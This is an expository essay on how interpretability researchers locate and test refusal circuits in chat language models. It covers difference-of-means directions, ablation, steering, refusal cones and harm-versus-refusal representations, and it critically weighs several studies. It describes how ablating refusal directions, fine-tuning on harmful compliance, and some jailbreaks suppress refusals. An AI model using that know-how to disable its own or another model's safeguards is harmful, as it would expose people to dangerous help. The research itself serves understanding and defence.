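# What refusal and suppression circuits explain about language model behaviour

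## What is claimed when a model is said to contain a refusal circuit

Chat assistants built on large language models decline some requests. For example, they usually answer a request for help breaking into a building with a short apology. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to find out which computations inside a model produce its behaviour, have reported directions, attention heads and learned features that seem to cause refusals, as well as parts that suppress particular words or statements. People tend to call any of these a refusal circuit, so the term is loose. Two research teams that use it may be studying different behaviours, scoring them differently, and making claims of very different strength about the part they found.

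### From tokens to a refusal

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and begins by looking up a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand of them) for every token in the input. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running vector at that position which every layer of the network reads from and adds to. A layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at one position without regard to the others. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a paper from which much later work on refusal starts, write one layer as a pair of additions:

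x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ (next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the residual stream at position i. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that if we ignore a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the vector after the last layer equals the original embedding plus everything the heads and MLPs added. This is why it makes sense to ask how much one head contributed to an output, or to remove its contribution.

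The network uses the last vector to compute a logit, or raw score, for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A typical refusal begins when a token such as "I", the start of "I cannot", gets a higher logit than a token such as "Sure".

A base model is a network that has only been pretrained, which means it has learned to predict the next token across a very large body of text. It does not reliably answer or refuse requests as an assistant would. In post-training, developers train it further on example conversations and on preferences between answers, until it complies with harmless requests and declines harmful ones. They also wrap each user message in a chat template, a fixed set of marker tokens that show where the message ends and the assistant's turn begins.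 Researchers focus on the markers after the message because anything that influences the first word of the answer has to pass through the residual stream at the last marker. Arditi and colleagues took their measurements at these markers. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) also measures there, and treats the token just before the response as the model's decision state.

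### Parts and interventions

An activation is the vector of numbers at some place in the network during a run. A direction is a unit vector r̂ in the space of activations. The coordinate of an activation x along that direction, r̂·x, is a single number that a researcher can read or change. For example, activations for "a wonderful film" would have a high coordinate along a sentiment direction, and activations for "a dreary film" would have a low one.

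A feature is a learned direction or unit that is active on a recognisable kind of input, such as text that mentions the colour blue. Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a small two-layer network trained to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of units, only a few of which may be active at a time. A transcoder is similar, but rebuilds the next layer's activations from the current ones. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, concede that the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature. They also report that autoencoders trained on pretraining text generally lack good units for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat-formatted text have them. So a failed search for a refusal feature may reflect the tool's training data more than the model. Barez and colleagues define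 a feature more strictly, requiring that it causally affect the expression of its concept. The looser definition is safer when the causal role is in dispute, because the stricter one makes causation part of the definition before experiments have established it.

A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that is said to carry out a particular computation. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues the sequence A B C A B with C. One attention head copies information about each token to the next position, and a later head uses this to find what followed the earlier B. Some circuits cover a whole data set of prompts and others cover a single prompt, so a trace of why a model refused one request does not by itself show how it refuses in general. A direction alone is not a circuit either, because it lets someone read a signal without identifying which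 heads and MLPs write that signal or which later components respond to it.

To find out whether a part matters, researchers interfere with it. Ablation removes a component's contribution: if setting one head's output to zero stops a model from continuing repeated sequences, the head was contributing to that ability. Some researchers substitute the head's average output over a data set, since zero has no special meaning for most activations. Ablating a direction means subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it:

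x′ = x − (r̂·x) r̂

An activation whose coordinate along r̂ was 7 now has coordinate 0, and its components perpendicular to r̂ are unchanged. Arditi and colleagues do this at every layer and token position so that the network can never represent the direction in its residual stream.

Activation addition, or steering, adds a vector to the activations to test whether this causes a behaviour. When Arditi and colleagues added their refusal vector at one layer of Gemma 7B, a small chat model from Google, the model refused to list three benefits of yoga, giving the reason that yoga could be dangerous.

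Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model with activations from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The experimenter then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one activation with its saved counterpart, and checks whether the logit for "Paris" rises relative to the logit for "Rome". The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. If the saved activations came from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, the same procedure would locate where the model represents the language of the prompt. For refusal, a harmful prompt and a harmless one should match in topic and wording as far as possible, or the patch will transfer information about topic as well as harm.

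Patching has two versions, which people easily confuse. Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that lacks it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the activation being replaced is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

### Which behaviour

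Researchers use the word "refusal" for more than declining harmful requests. Joad and colleagues built eleven sets of prompts. Some ask for harmful or inappropriate content, some ask for what the model cannot do or assume that it has a body, some are too incomplete or ambiguous to answer, and one set consists of harmless prompts that a model may refuse by mistake. In reply, a model may cite a policy, ask for missing context, or politely change the subject. *RefusalBench* (2025) tests whether a model that answers from documents declines when a question is unanswerable, and whether it gives the right reason for declining. Experiments are needed to show whether a model uses the same components when it lacks an answer as when it withholds one. Finding a component that controls refusals of harmful requests does not, by itself, show how the same model declines a question about a person who does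 not appear in its training data.

Suppression is narrower than any of these. A component suppresses an output when it lowers the probability of something that other components make more likely, and the model may still answer the request in full. Heimersheim and Nanda mention attention heads that consistently make the correct answer less likely, so disrupting them improves the model's performance. Something inside a model might also suppress a certain kind of report, such as reports about the model's own states, while leaving its other outputs unaffected. A count of refusals could miss both cases, since the model need not refuse anything.

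And some refusals may not come from the language model at all. *RefusalBench* (2026), a different benchmark with the same name, tested commercial models with prompts about biological research. In one of its test runs, the great majority of refusals from Anthropic's models were content-filter responses returned by the company's interface. If a filter is a separate system, studying the chat model's activations won't explain what the filter blocks.

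### How researchers score a refusal

Experiments on refusal produce thousands of replies, and few teams read them all. The easiest way to classify them is to search for stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues use a list of twelve, including "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot", and count a reply as a refusal if it contains any of them. Their own examples show that this method can misclassify replies. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, a modified model generated an offer to help, followed by an explanation that the Earth is round. The method counts this as a non-refusal, although the reply contains nothing harmful. Another modified model's reply began with "As an AI" and "I cannot" but then gave the harmful outline requested, and the method counts it as a refusal.

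A second score needs no reply at all. It looks only at the probabilities for the first token of the answer. If P is the total probability of the tokens with which a given model usually begins its refusals (for Gemma, just the "I" of "I cannot"), the score is the log-odds

log(P / (1 − P)),

which is 0 when P is one half and about 4.6 when P is 0.99. It is fast, and unlike a yes-or-no label it registers small effects. But it is blind to everything after the first token, so a model that begins "I" and continues "can certainly help" counts as refusing. Reasoning models make matters worse, because they write out a long chain of thought before they answer or decline, and the first token of that text need not reveal which it will be. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, who worked with such models, reports that simple checks for "I" or "Sure" do not work.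 The weakness can also enter a study early on. Arditi and colleagues used the first-token score to choose their refusal direction from a set of candidates, and only afterwards tested the chosen direction on full replies.

The remaining option is a judge, a second model that reads the reply and labels it. Llama Guard 2, which Arditi and colleagues run alongside their phrase list, labels a reply as safe or unsafe, and a safe reply need not be a refusal. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) has its judge count a reply as a refusal if it gives no substantive help or offers a safe alternative, so a redirection that another team would call compliance raises the refusal rate. In that study, two judge models agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (a measure of agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect), and native speakers of the Indian languages in the study mostly confirmed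 the main judge's labels. But two models can evidently share a mistake, since in Telugu agreement with the native speaker fell to 0.56, and four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements.

Ready-made classifiers can also misclassify responses, because their generic training data may not cover the way a particular application refuses (*Measuring What Matters*, 2025). Even the direction of the error can change with the model. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) found that, on harmless prompts, the judge Llama Guard 3 usually reported fewer refusals than phrase matching for post-trained versions of Gemma but more for the base model (3.2% against 0.4%), which does not reliably use the stock phrases. Using a phrase list to compare a model before and after post-training therefore partly measures a change in wording.

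Winninger adds that rewording a judge's instructions can shift its scores, and that some replies are hard to grade even by hand, such as one that explains how to make a bomb with soap as the main ingredient. He considers measurement the main problem with his own study, and he thinks results across papers are very hard to compare because most rely on simple heuristics. That seems right, although a drop from near-total refusal to almost none will show up under most ways of scoring, while a difference of a few percentage points between two methods may not.

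### Four strengths of claim

Once the behaviour and the score are fixed, a researcher who points to a component could be making at least four claims, each stronger than the one before it.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The component's activity goes together with refusal | Its activations differ between refused and answered prompts |
| Control | Changing the component changes refusal | Ablation removes refusals or addition induces them, and comparable random changes do not |
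| Use | The model relies on the component when nobody intervenes | Swapping in values from ordinary runs changes refusal as predicted, and its known inputs and outputs fit |
| Explanation | Citing the component explains the refusal | An account of how it comes to be active and what follows, which predicts refusals on new prompts |

Activations that correlate with refusal are easy to find, because chat models refuse nearly all the harmful prompts in the usual data sets and answer nearly all the harmless ones. Anything that correlates with harm, or merely with the vocabulary of crime, will therefore correlate with refusal too. Researchers often establish a correlation with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables.

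Showing that a component controls refusal requires intervening on it, and researchers who do this use "sufficient" in two senses. Barez and colleagues call a circuit necessary if ablating it degrades the behaviour, and they score necessity as the fraction of performance lost. If refusals fall from 90 in a hundred to 9, necessity is 0.9. They call a circuit sufficient if it still reproduces the behaviour when activations from a contrasting run replace those in the rest of the model. Arditi and colleagues describe their direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal, but they test sufficiency by adding the vector to an otherwise intact model, where all the other parts still run and may produce most of the behaviour. Both tests of sufficiency are legitimate, but adding the vector shows only that the direction can set off a refusal, not that it contains the mechanism that produces one.

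Showing that a component can control refusal also does not show that the model normally uses it to refuse. An added vector may push activations to values that no ordinary prompt produces, and later layers may respond to it for reasons that play no part in normal refusals. Joad and colleagues present their steering and ablation as tests of whether a direction is relevant, and do not claim that it causally mediates refusal. Patching is somewhat better evidence because the activations it inserts come from real runs, though the combination of old and new activations may still never occur naturally. Even a component that the model does use may not explain every refusal, since the model might use it on most prompts and refuse the rest through a different mechanism. Barez and colleagues note that a direction which steers refusal need not be the model's only representation of refusal, and that the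 circuits researchers find typically account for 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

There is less agreement on what else an explanation requires. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to accomplish other practical goals with the network. Predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs is demanding, but the second criterion is far easier to meet. Steering a model is a practical goal, so someone who can only switch refusals on and off might satisfy it. Claims of control are therefore better kept separate from claims of explanation, which also need some account of what determines whether the switch is on or off.

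Explaining a refusal by saying that a component recognises harm and decides to refuse is open to a regress objection, even if the model demonstrably uses that component. The explanation credits the component with the ability it was meant to explain. The component then needs the same explanation, unless researchers can break its work down into operations so simple that none of them has to recognise or decide anything.

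## The refusal direction and the evidence for more than one

The idea that a single direction controls refusal comes from Arditi and colleagues, who studied 13 open chat models from five families: Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3. The models range from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and differ in the kind of post-training they received. In each model, ablating one direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding the corresponding vector made the model refuse harmless ones. Other researchers have since found more directions with the same effects, and some conclude that refusal has several mechanisms.

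### A vector from two averages

To find the direction in a given model, Arditi and colleagues ran it on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones. The harmful instructions came from four collections that researchers use to test safety training, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday requests. They averaged the activations for each group at a given layer and template token, and subtracted one average from the other:

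r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

This is the difference of means. The length of r is the distance between the two averages, and dividing r by its length gives the unit vector r̂. Every combination of layer and template token gives a different r, and the researchers kept one for each model.

Real activations have thousands of components, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Suppose the harmful average is (4, 6) and the harmless average is (1, 2). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). Now take a prompt with activation x = (3, 1). Its coordinate along r̂ is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, so the part of x that lies along the direction is 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08). Ablation subtracts that part:

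x′ = (3, 1) − (1.56, 2.08) = (1.44, −1.08)

The coordinate of x′ along r̂ is 0. Adding r to x instead gives (6, 5), whose coordinate is 7.6, close to the harmful average's 7.2.

Ablation sets the coordinate to 0 for both harmful and harmless prompts. The harmless average in this example is 2.2, so ablation does not give a harmful prompt the value a harmless one would have, and 0 may be a value that neither kind normally produces. An ablated model that answers a harmful request is therefore not necessarily in the state it would be in if it had represented the request as harmless.

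Arditi and colleagues tested the directions on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests kept separate from the training prompts. Ablating the directions reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding them increased refusals of harmless ones. Ablation left other abilities mostly intact. For the largest model in each family, scores on three standard tests of knowledge, science questions and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which covers conspiracy theories, stereotypes and other common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. This drop is not very surprising, since the test comes close to subjects that models are trained to be careful about.

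### What removal and addition can show

Arditi and colleagues conclude from these results that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. They tested necessity by removing the direction at every layer and token position, but tested sufficiency by adding it at every token position at only one layer.

Removing a direction everywhere is a demanding test of whether a model can refuse without it, because no later layer can write the signal back along that direction. But the test does not show what the signal does. An early layer might mark the request as harmful along r̂, and a later layer might read that mark and start a refusal. Or the model might recognise harm elsewhere, and a late layer might write along r̂ only to make the answer begin with an apology. Ablating r̂ would stop the model from refusing in both cases.

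Whether a model needs the direction to refuse also depends on the rest of the prompt. Llama 2's default system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message, contains explicit safety guidelines. After Arditi and colleagues removed the direction from Llama-2 70B, a classifier judged that the model complied with 62.9% of a separate set of 159 harmful requests without a system prompt, but only 4.4% with the default one. On Qwen 72B, the default system prompt made almost no difference. So Llama 2 can apparently refuse without the direction when the prompt contains safety guidelines. The single-direction result also doesn't extend to every later model, since one attempt to remove refusal from GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, by ablating a single direction failed.

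To test whether the vector was sufficient to cause refusal, the researchers added it to the tokens of the user's request as well as to the template tokens. For a request about yoga, the later layers therefore receive activations that have been shifted towards the average harmful prompt at every token. If the model refuses, this shows that the shift leads the rest of the network to produce a refusal, but not whether it does so by representing the request as harmful or by triggering refusal directly.

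If a model still writes coherent answers after a small set of neurons is ablated, it can write fluently without them. Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, go further and take such answers as confirming that the neurons act as a refusal gate on an otherwise capable model. But the answers would also be coherent if the neurons detected harm and some other component did the gating, so their coherence does not confirm that the neurons are the gate.

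### Refusal, harm or danger

The 128 harmful prompts and the 128 harmless ones differ in subject, wording, authorship and purpose, as well as in harmfulness and in how the model responds to them. A difference of means combines all of these differences. If the harmful prompts mention crime more often, r contains a component for crime, even if that component doesn't affect whether the model refuses. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They use "refusal direction" to describe what the direction does under intervention, and say that it may represent "harm" or "danger", or may have no simple meaning.

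The yoga example fits the interpretation of the direction as danger fairly well. The steered Gemma model said that poses can strain the body and that nobody should try them without proper guidance. But a model pushed into starting its answer with "I am unable to" still has to finish the sentence, and in its training data such openings usually lead to a remark about danger. We can't tell from a single reply whether the model refused because it represented yoga as dangerous, or called yoga dangerous because it was already refusing.

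A better way to separate harm from refusal is to compare prompts that differ in only one of them. Joad and colleagues sorted prompts into four groups: harmful and refused, harmful and answered, harmless and refused, and harmless and answered. The usual refusal direction comes from comparing the first group with the last, so harm and refusal vary together. Comparing the two harmless groups varies only refusal, and should give roughly the same direction if the usual one represents refusal alone. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between the two directions averaged about 0.10, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. Joad and colleagues take this to mean that the usual direction reflects the contrast between harmful and harmless requests and isn't a general axis of refusal.

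I would expect the real overlap to be somewhat larger than that figure suggests.

Other comparisons in the same study support this. Joad and colleagues held harm fixed by comparing harmful prompts that the model refused with harmful prompts that it answered. The resulting direction had a cosine of about 0.47 with the usual one, so the usual direction does seem to carry some information about refusal. On a different data set, the cosine for refused harmless prompts rose from 0.10 to 0.39. The direction for those prompts is also less stable, since estimates from separate halves of the data had a cosine of 0.77, compared with 0.92 for the usual direction. The "refusal direction" is therefore a mixture of harm and refusal, and harm probably has the larger share.

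### Many directions that each control refusal

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) first specified what a refusal direction must do, then used gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, to search for vectors that do it. Adding more of the vector must make refusal steadily more likely. Ablating it must stop the model from refusing harmful prompts and leave its answers to harmless prompts unchanged.

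In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, the search found directions that controlled refusal about as well as the difference of means, or better, with less damage to other behaviour. Gemma 2 9B, for example, scored 61.1 on TruthfulQA without intervention, 52.8 with the difference of means ablated, and 56.7 with the new direction ablated. Across seven models, the drop in TruthfulQA score was 40% smaller on average with the new directions. This is further evidence that the difference of means includes components that refusal does not depend on.

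The researchers then looked for whole regions of such directions. They searched for perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, b_N such that every vector in the set

{λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and not all of them 0}

controls refusal. They call this set a concept cone. With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8), which would strengthen refusal along one axis and weaken it along the other. To test a cone, Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 directions from it at random, ablated each one separately and scored the replies. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen models supported higher-dimensional cones than smaller ones, possibly because their residual streams are wider and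 have room for more perpendicular directions.

Ablating either of two perpendicular directions is enough to stop a refusal. This is odd, because if each belonged to a separate mechanism that could produce a refusal on its own, the model would still refuse through the other one. One possibility is that ablating the first direction also disturbs the second. Ablation leaves perpendicular components unchanged at the point where it is applied, but the next layer computes its output from the altered activation and may then write less along the second direction. Wollschläger and colleagues checked this by finding a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference of means. Ablating either of the two weakened the other in later layers, so perpendicular directions can still belong to one mechanism.

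They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer. The search still found several directions that were independent of the difference of means and of one another. Each had more effect on refusal than a random vector, though the effect shrank with each direction found. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several of them together stopped more refusals than ablating one, and ablating four or more stopped more than ablating the difference of means. Ablating several differences of means from different layers brought no such gain. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal.

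That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because independent signals can still feed a common mechanism. For example, a late component could add up three signals and start a refusal if the total is above 5. A harmful prompt sets each signal to 2, for a total of 6, and the model refuses. Removing any one signal brings the total down to 4, and the model answers. Strengthening any one signal enough on a harmless prompt makes the model refuse. The three signals need not affect each other, so they would count as representationally independent. If the totals vary from prompt to prompt, removing two signals will also stop more refusals than removing one. These results resemble what the experiments found, even though a single component determines whether the model refuses.

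The training targets are another weakness. The search needs example texts that the altered model should produce, and Wollschläger and colleagues generated them by adding the difference-of-means direction to obtain refusals and ablating it to obtain answers. The search therefore trained every new direction to reproduce effects of the old one. The researchers acknowledge that these shared targets may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms. The search also optimises for control, so it finds vectors that change the model's behaviour when someone intervenes, whether or not the model normally relies on them.

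Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof that each model has a direction whose removal suppresses refusal and whose addition induces it. The cones are compatible with this claim because they contain many such directions. However, they rule out there being only one, which is how a reader might easily interpret "a single direction". Neither result establishes how many mechanisms there are, because the number of directions that can disrupt a process is weak evidence of the number of processes.

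### Different reasons for refusing

The original experiments used only harmful requests, so they could not show whether a model declines in the same way when it has other reasons to refuse. Joad and colleagues assembled eleven sets of prompts that help answer this. For each set, they computed a difference of means between 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 harmless ones, in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B.

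In Gemma, some pairs of directions were almost parallel and others nearly perpendicular. The directions for help with crime and for hate speech had a cosine of 0.92, while the direction for incomplete requests had a cosine of only 0.13 with the general safety direction. Sampling noise does not explain these differences, because repeated estimates from the same kind of prompt had cosines above 0.95. If anything, the design makes the directions look more similar than they are, because ten of the eleven share the same pool of harmless prompts and any peculiarity of that pool appears in all ten.

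When Joad and colleagues steered with these directions, the differences largely disappeared. They tested 200 prompts, divided equally among the four combinations of harmful or harmless and refused or answered. At the steering strength they report for Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and at least 93% of the harmless ones. They conclude that the directions act as a shared one-dimensional control knob.

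But when steering is strong enough to make a model refuse nearly everything, even quite different directions would look alike. Weaker steering reveals some differences. At 60% of that strength, the direction for incomplete requests made Gemma refuse 47% of the harmless prompts, while the directions for crime and hate speech made it refuse all of them. The refusal rate on harmful prompts helps little in comparing the directions, because it was already 89% or higher at the weakest setting in the Gemma tests. The direction for incomplete requests was also an exception in Qwen, where steering with it barely changed refusal rates.

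Simple geometry could account for much of the similarity. If a direction has a cosine of 0.5 with some shared refusal direction, moving the activation by 100 along that direction also moves it by 50 along the shared one. Two mechanisms that feed the same late component would give the same result, as in the threshold example. The scoring also contributes, because the classifier counts both "I don't understand" and "that is illegal" as refusals, so directions that produce quite different behaviour can get the same score.

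The replies did differ by direction. With the direction from prompts that treat the model as a person, all of Gemma's refusals of harmful requests cited its limitations as a program. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of its refusals described the request as unclear, even though it was clear. The safety directions mostly led to remarks about harm or the law. The pattern was less clear in the other two models, where the direction for treating the model as a person most often produced safety refusals. Each figure comes from only 25 prompts.

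Ablation separated the kinds of refusal more clearly than steering did. When Joad and colleagues removed one safety direction from Gemma, the model stopped refusing requests about crime, hate speech and inappropriate topics altogether. It still declined between 34% and 45% of the requests that were incomplete, had no determinate answer, exceeded its abilities or treated it as a person. More than half of the refusals in these categories also disappeared, which suggests that they depend partly on the safety direction and partly on something else. Refusals that occur because the model does not recognise a name may be different from both kinds.

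Joad and colleagues also ablated the eleven directions one at a time and tested each on a common pool of prompts. In Gemma, no single direction stopped more than about 14% of refusals. In their main results, they report that a direction from a mixture of all eleven sets stopped 81.1% in Gemma, 69.5% in Llama and 87.1% in Qwen, and they infer that the different refusals share a common core. This inference is much less secure given their appendix, where the same three percentages belong to directions from more carefully selected prompts: the best of five attempts for Gemma and Llama, and a curated pool from a single data set for Qwen. Plain mixing of the eleven sets stopped only 45.8%, 37.9% and 35.0% on average.

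The results also varied widely with the prompts sampled. In Qwen, five samples with the same mix gave figures from 16.8% to 63.8%. If drawing a different few dozen prompts can change the results this much, a direction's failure to transfer from one kind of refusal to another is weak evidence that the two kinds have separate mechanisms.

Sparse autoencoders provide another argument for a common core. For each of eleven prompt sets, Joad and colleagues ranked the features in Gemma by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. The top 1,000 features for any two sets had between 731 and 977 in common. They also report that at least 878 features appear in all eleven lists at each layer, but this contradicts the first result, since any two lists would then share at least 878. A steering test is more convincing. Adding the average direction of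 ten top features for a set raised refusals in much the same way as adding the difference of means, while random features had much weaker effects.

### Two circuits or a shared last stage

A model that refuses for different reasons could have a complete circuit for each reason, or separate detectors that all activate the same final stage. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, investigated which is true of Gemma-2-9B by comparing refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions about the model itself, such as a request to reveal its system prompt.

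For each kind, Khindkar and Povarova fitted a linear classifier at layer 20 to ten prompts of that kind and ten ordinary questions. The two directions had a cosine of 0.25, an angle of about 75 degrees. As they point out, with so few prompts and 3,584 dimensions, some classifier will always separate the groups perfectly, so the evidence has to come from the interventions.

In the first of these they ablated 250 sparse autoencoder features associated with each kind. Ablating the features for harmful requests reduced refusals of those requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Ablating the other set reduced refusals of questions about the model to 35% and refusals of harmful requests only to 95%. Ablating random features had no effect. The evidence for a clean separation is weaker than these figures suggest, because the drop to 35% was measured with a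 classifier that looks for typical phrases. When a judge model rated each reply's compliance from 0 to 5, the rating for questions about the model rose by only 0.20, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.55. Gemma had mostly replaced formal refusals with changes of subject. For harmful requests the rating rose by 0.85, with an interval that excluded zero.

They also added the difference of means for harmful requests to Gemma's activations on ten questions about the model. Gemma still refused most of them, but used more safety language. Words and phrases such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while random vectors of the same length gave at most 2.16. When asked for the text of its safety guidelines, the steered model replied that it could not provide information that might be used to hurt people. The word list includes "I cannot provide", so part of the increase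 reflects more formulaic refusals. This test is still more informative than steering a model until it refuses everything, because the decision stays almost the same and only the stated reason changes. Adding the direction for questions about the model to harmful requests had a much smaller effect.

The argument for two circuits relies on repeating the ablations at other depths. At layer 9, ablating the features for harmful requests raised compliance with such requests by only 0.05, while ablating those for questions about the model raised compliance with such questions by 0.35. At layer 20, the rises were 0.85 for harmful requests and 0.20 for questions about the model. Khindkar and Povarova argue that this difference between layers favours two distinct circuits over two detectors with a shared final stage.

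The profiles do not favour either account. Two detectors with a shared final stage could easily operate at different depths, since a model might detect a question about its system prompt several layers before it detects that a request is dangerous. The accounts differ in their predictions for late layers, where a shared stage would contribute to both kinds of refusal. At layer 31, ablating the features for harmful requests raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.75 and with questions about the model by 0.65. Khindkar and Povarova attribute this to layer 31's role in producing refusal language, and many of the top features there do respond to apologies and warnings. But a late component that produces refusal language for both kinds of request is very close to what the shared-stage account predicts.

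The data are too limited to establish that account either. The interval for the effect at layer 31 runs from 0.05 to 1.35, the tests used at most 20 prompts of each kind, and the researchers examined only 3 of the model's 42 layers. To decide between the accounts, someone would have to identify the components that read each signal and check whether both kinds of refusal depend on the same late components.

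## How a harmful request is turned into a refusal

Earlier computation in the model produces the signal along the refusal direction, and switching that signal on or off doesn't show what normally sets it. Several teams have looked for the cause by reading activations at different tokens, swapping activations between matched prompts, and tracing which heads and MLPs write along the direction. Most find that a model represents the harm in a request separately from its refusal, but they agree much less on how many components turn the representation of harm into a refusal.

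### Harm at one token, refusal at another

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the chat template after it. They used Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. Both tokens can receive information from the whole instruction through attention, but the template tokens matter a good deal for refusal. Without them, refusals of harmful instructions fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2.

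As Joad and colleagues did later, the researchers collected exceptions: harmful instructions that a model had answered, and harmless ones that it had refused. Llama 3, for instance, would not name the easiest way to sever one's employment with a company. At each layer they averaged the activations for refused harmful instructions and for answered harmless ones, and scored the exceptional prompts against the two averages:

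s = cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless)

Here h is the prompt's activation and each μ is an average. A prompt with cosines of 0.7 and 0.5 scores 0.2, so it lies closer to the harmful average. At the last instruction token, harmful prompts the model had answered mostly scored above zero and harmless prompts it had refused mostly scored below, so the activations grouped by harm. At the last template token both signs flipped, so the activations grouped by whether the model refused.

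The split between the two tokens can't be complete, though. Each activation depends only on the current and earlier tokens, so the last instruction token has the same activation whether or not a template follows. Without a template, the model begins its reply from that token and still refuses between 59% and 85% of harmful instructions. The activation that represents harm is therefore enough to start most refusals. The choice of prompts may also account for part of the reversal. With the template, the models refused almost every prompt in two of the harmful data sets, so the researchers added answered prompts from a third set, which may differ from the others in ways besides the model's response.

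The causal evidence is better. Zhao and colleagues took the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions, measured at the last instruction token, and called it the harmfulness direction. In Llama 3, steering along this direction made the model refuse up to 94% of harmless instructions, compared with 100% for the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models. Since both directions can produce refusals, we can't tell from refusal rates alone whether they do different things.

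The researchers therefore designed a task in which the two directions should lead to opposite answers. After a harmless instruction, they asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Steering should change the answer to "Certainly" if it makes the model treat the instruction as harmful, but leave it at "No" if it only pushes the model to decline. Adding the harmfulness direction changed answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". With harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the judgement, but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

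This test goes further than the yoga example, where the model might have called yoga dangerous only because it was already refusing. But Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, whereas they added the refusal direction to every token, including the template, because adding it to the instruction alone had little effect. The refusal direction could therefore have pushed the model towards "No" as it answered, hiding any change in its judgement of the instruction. The test is stronger evidence that the harmfulness direction affects judgements of harm than that the refusal direction does not.

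A later attempt to repeat the test had mixed results. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that a harm direction flipped 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it flipped 23% at first, but none in a later test that used a steering vector of matched length and a random direction for comparison.

Harm does not seem to be a single signal either. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of only 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. Subtracting a category's own harmfulness direction changed the model's judgement on all the hate and violence prompts, but on only 32% of the political campaigning prompts. Several harm signals may therefore feed into a more uniform refusal signal, roughly like separate detectors that share a final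 stage.

### When a model registers harm and still complies

If a model answers a request it has recognised as harmful, the failure happened after recognition. Zhao and colleagues looked for such cases among jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Some kinds of jailbreak lowered the refusal score but often left the harm score high, while persuasive rewordings sometimes lowered the harm score. The researchers also trained models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harm scores for those requests barely changed.

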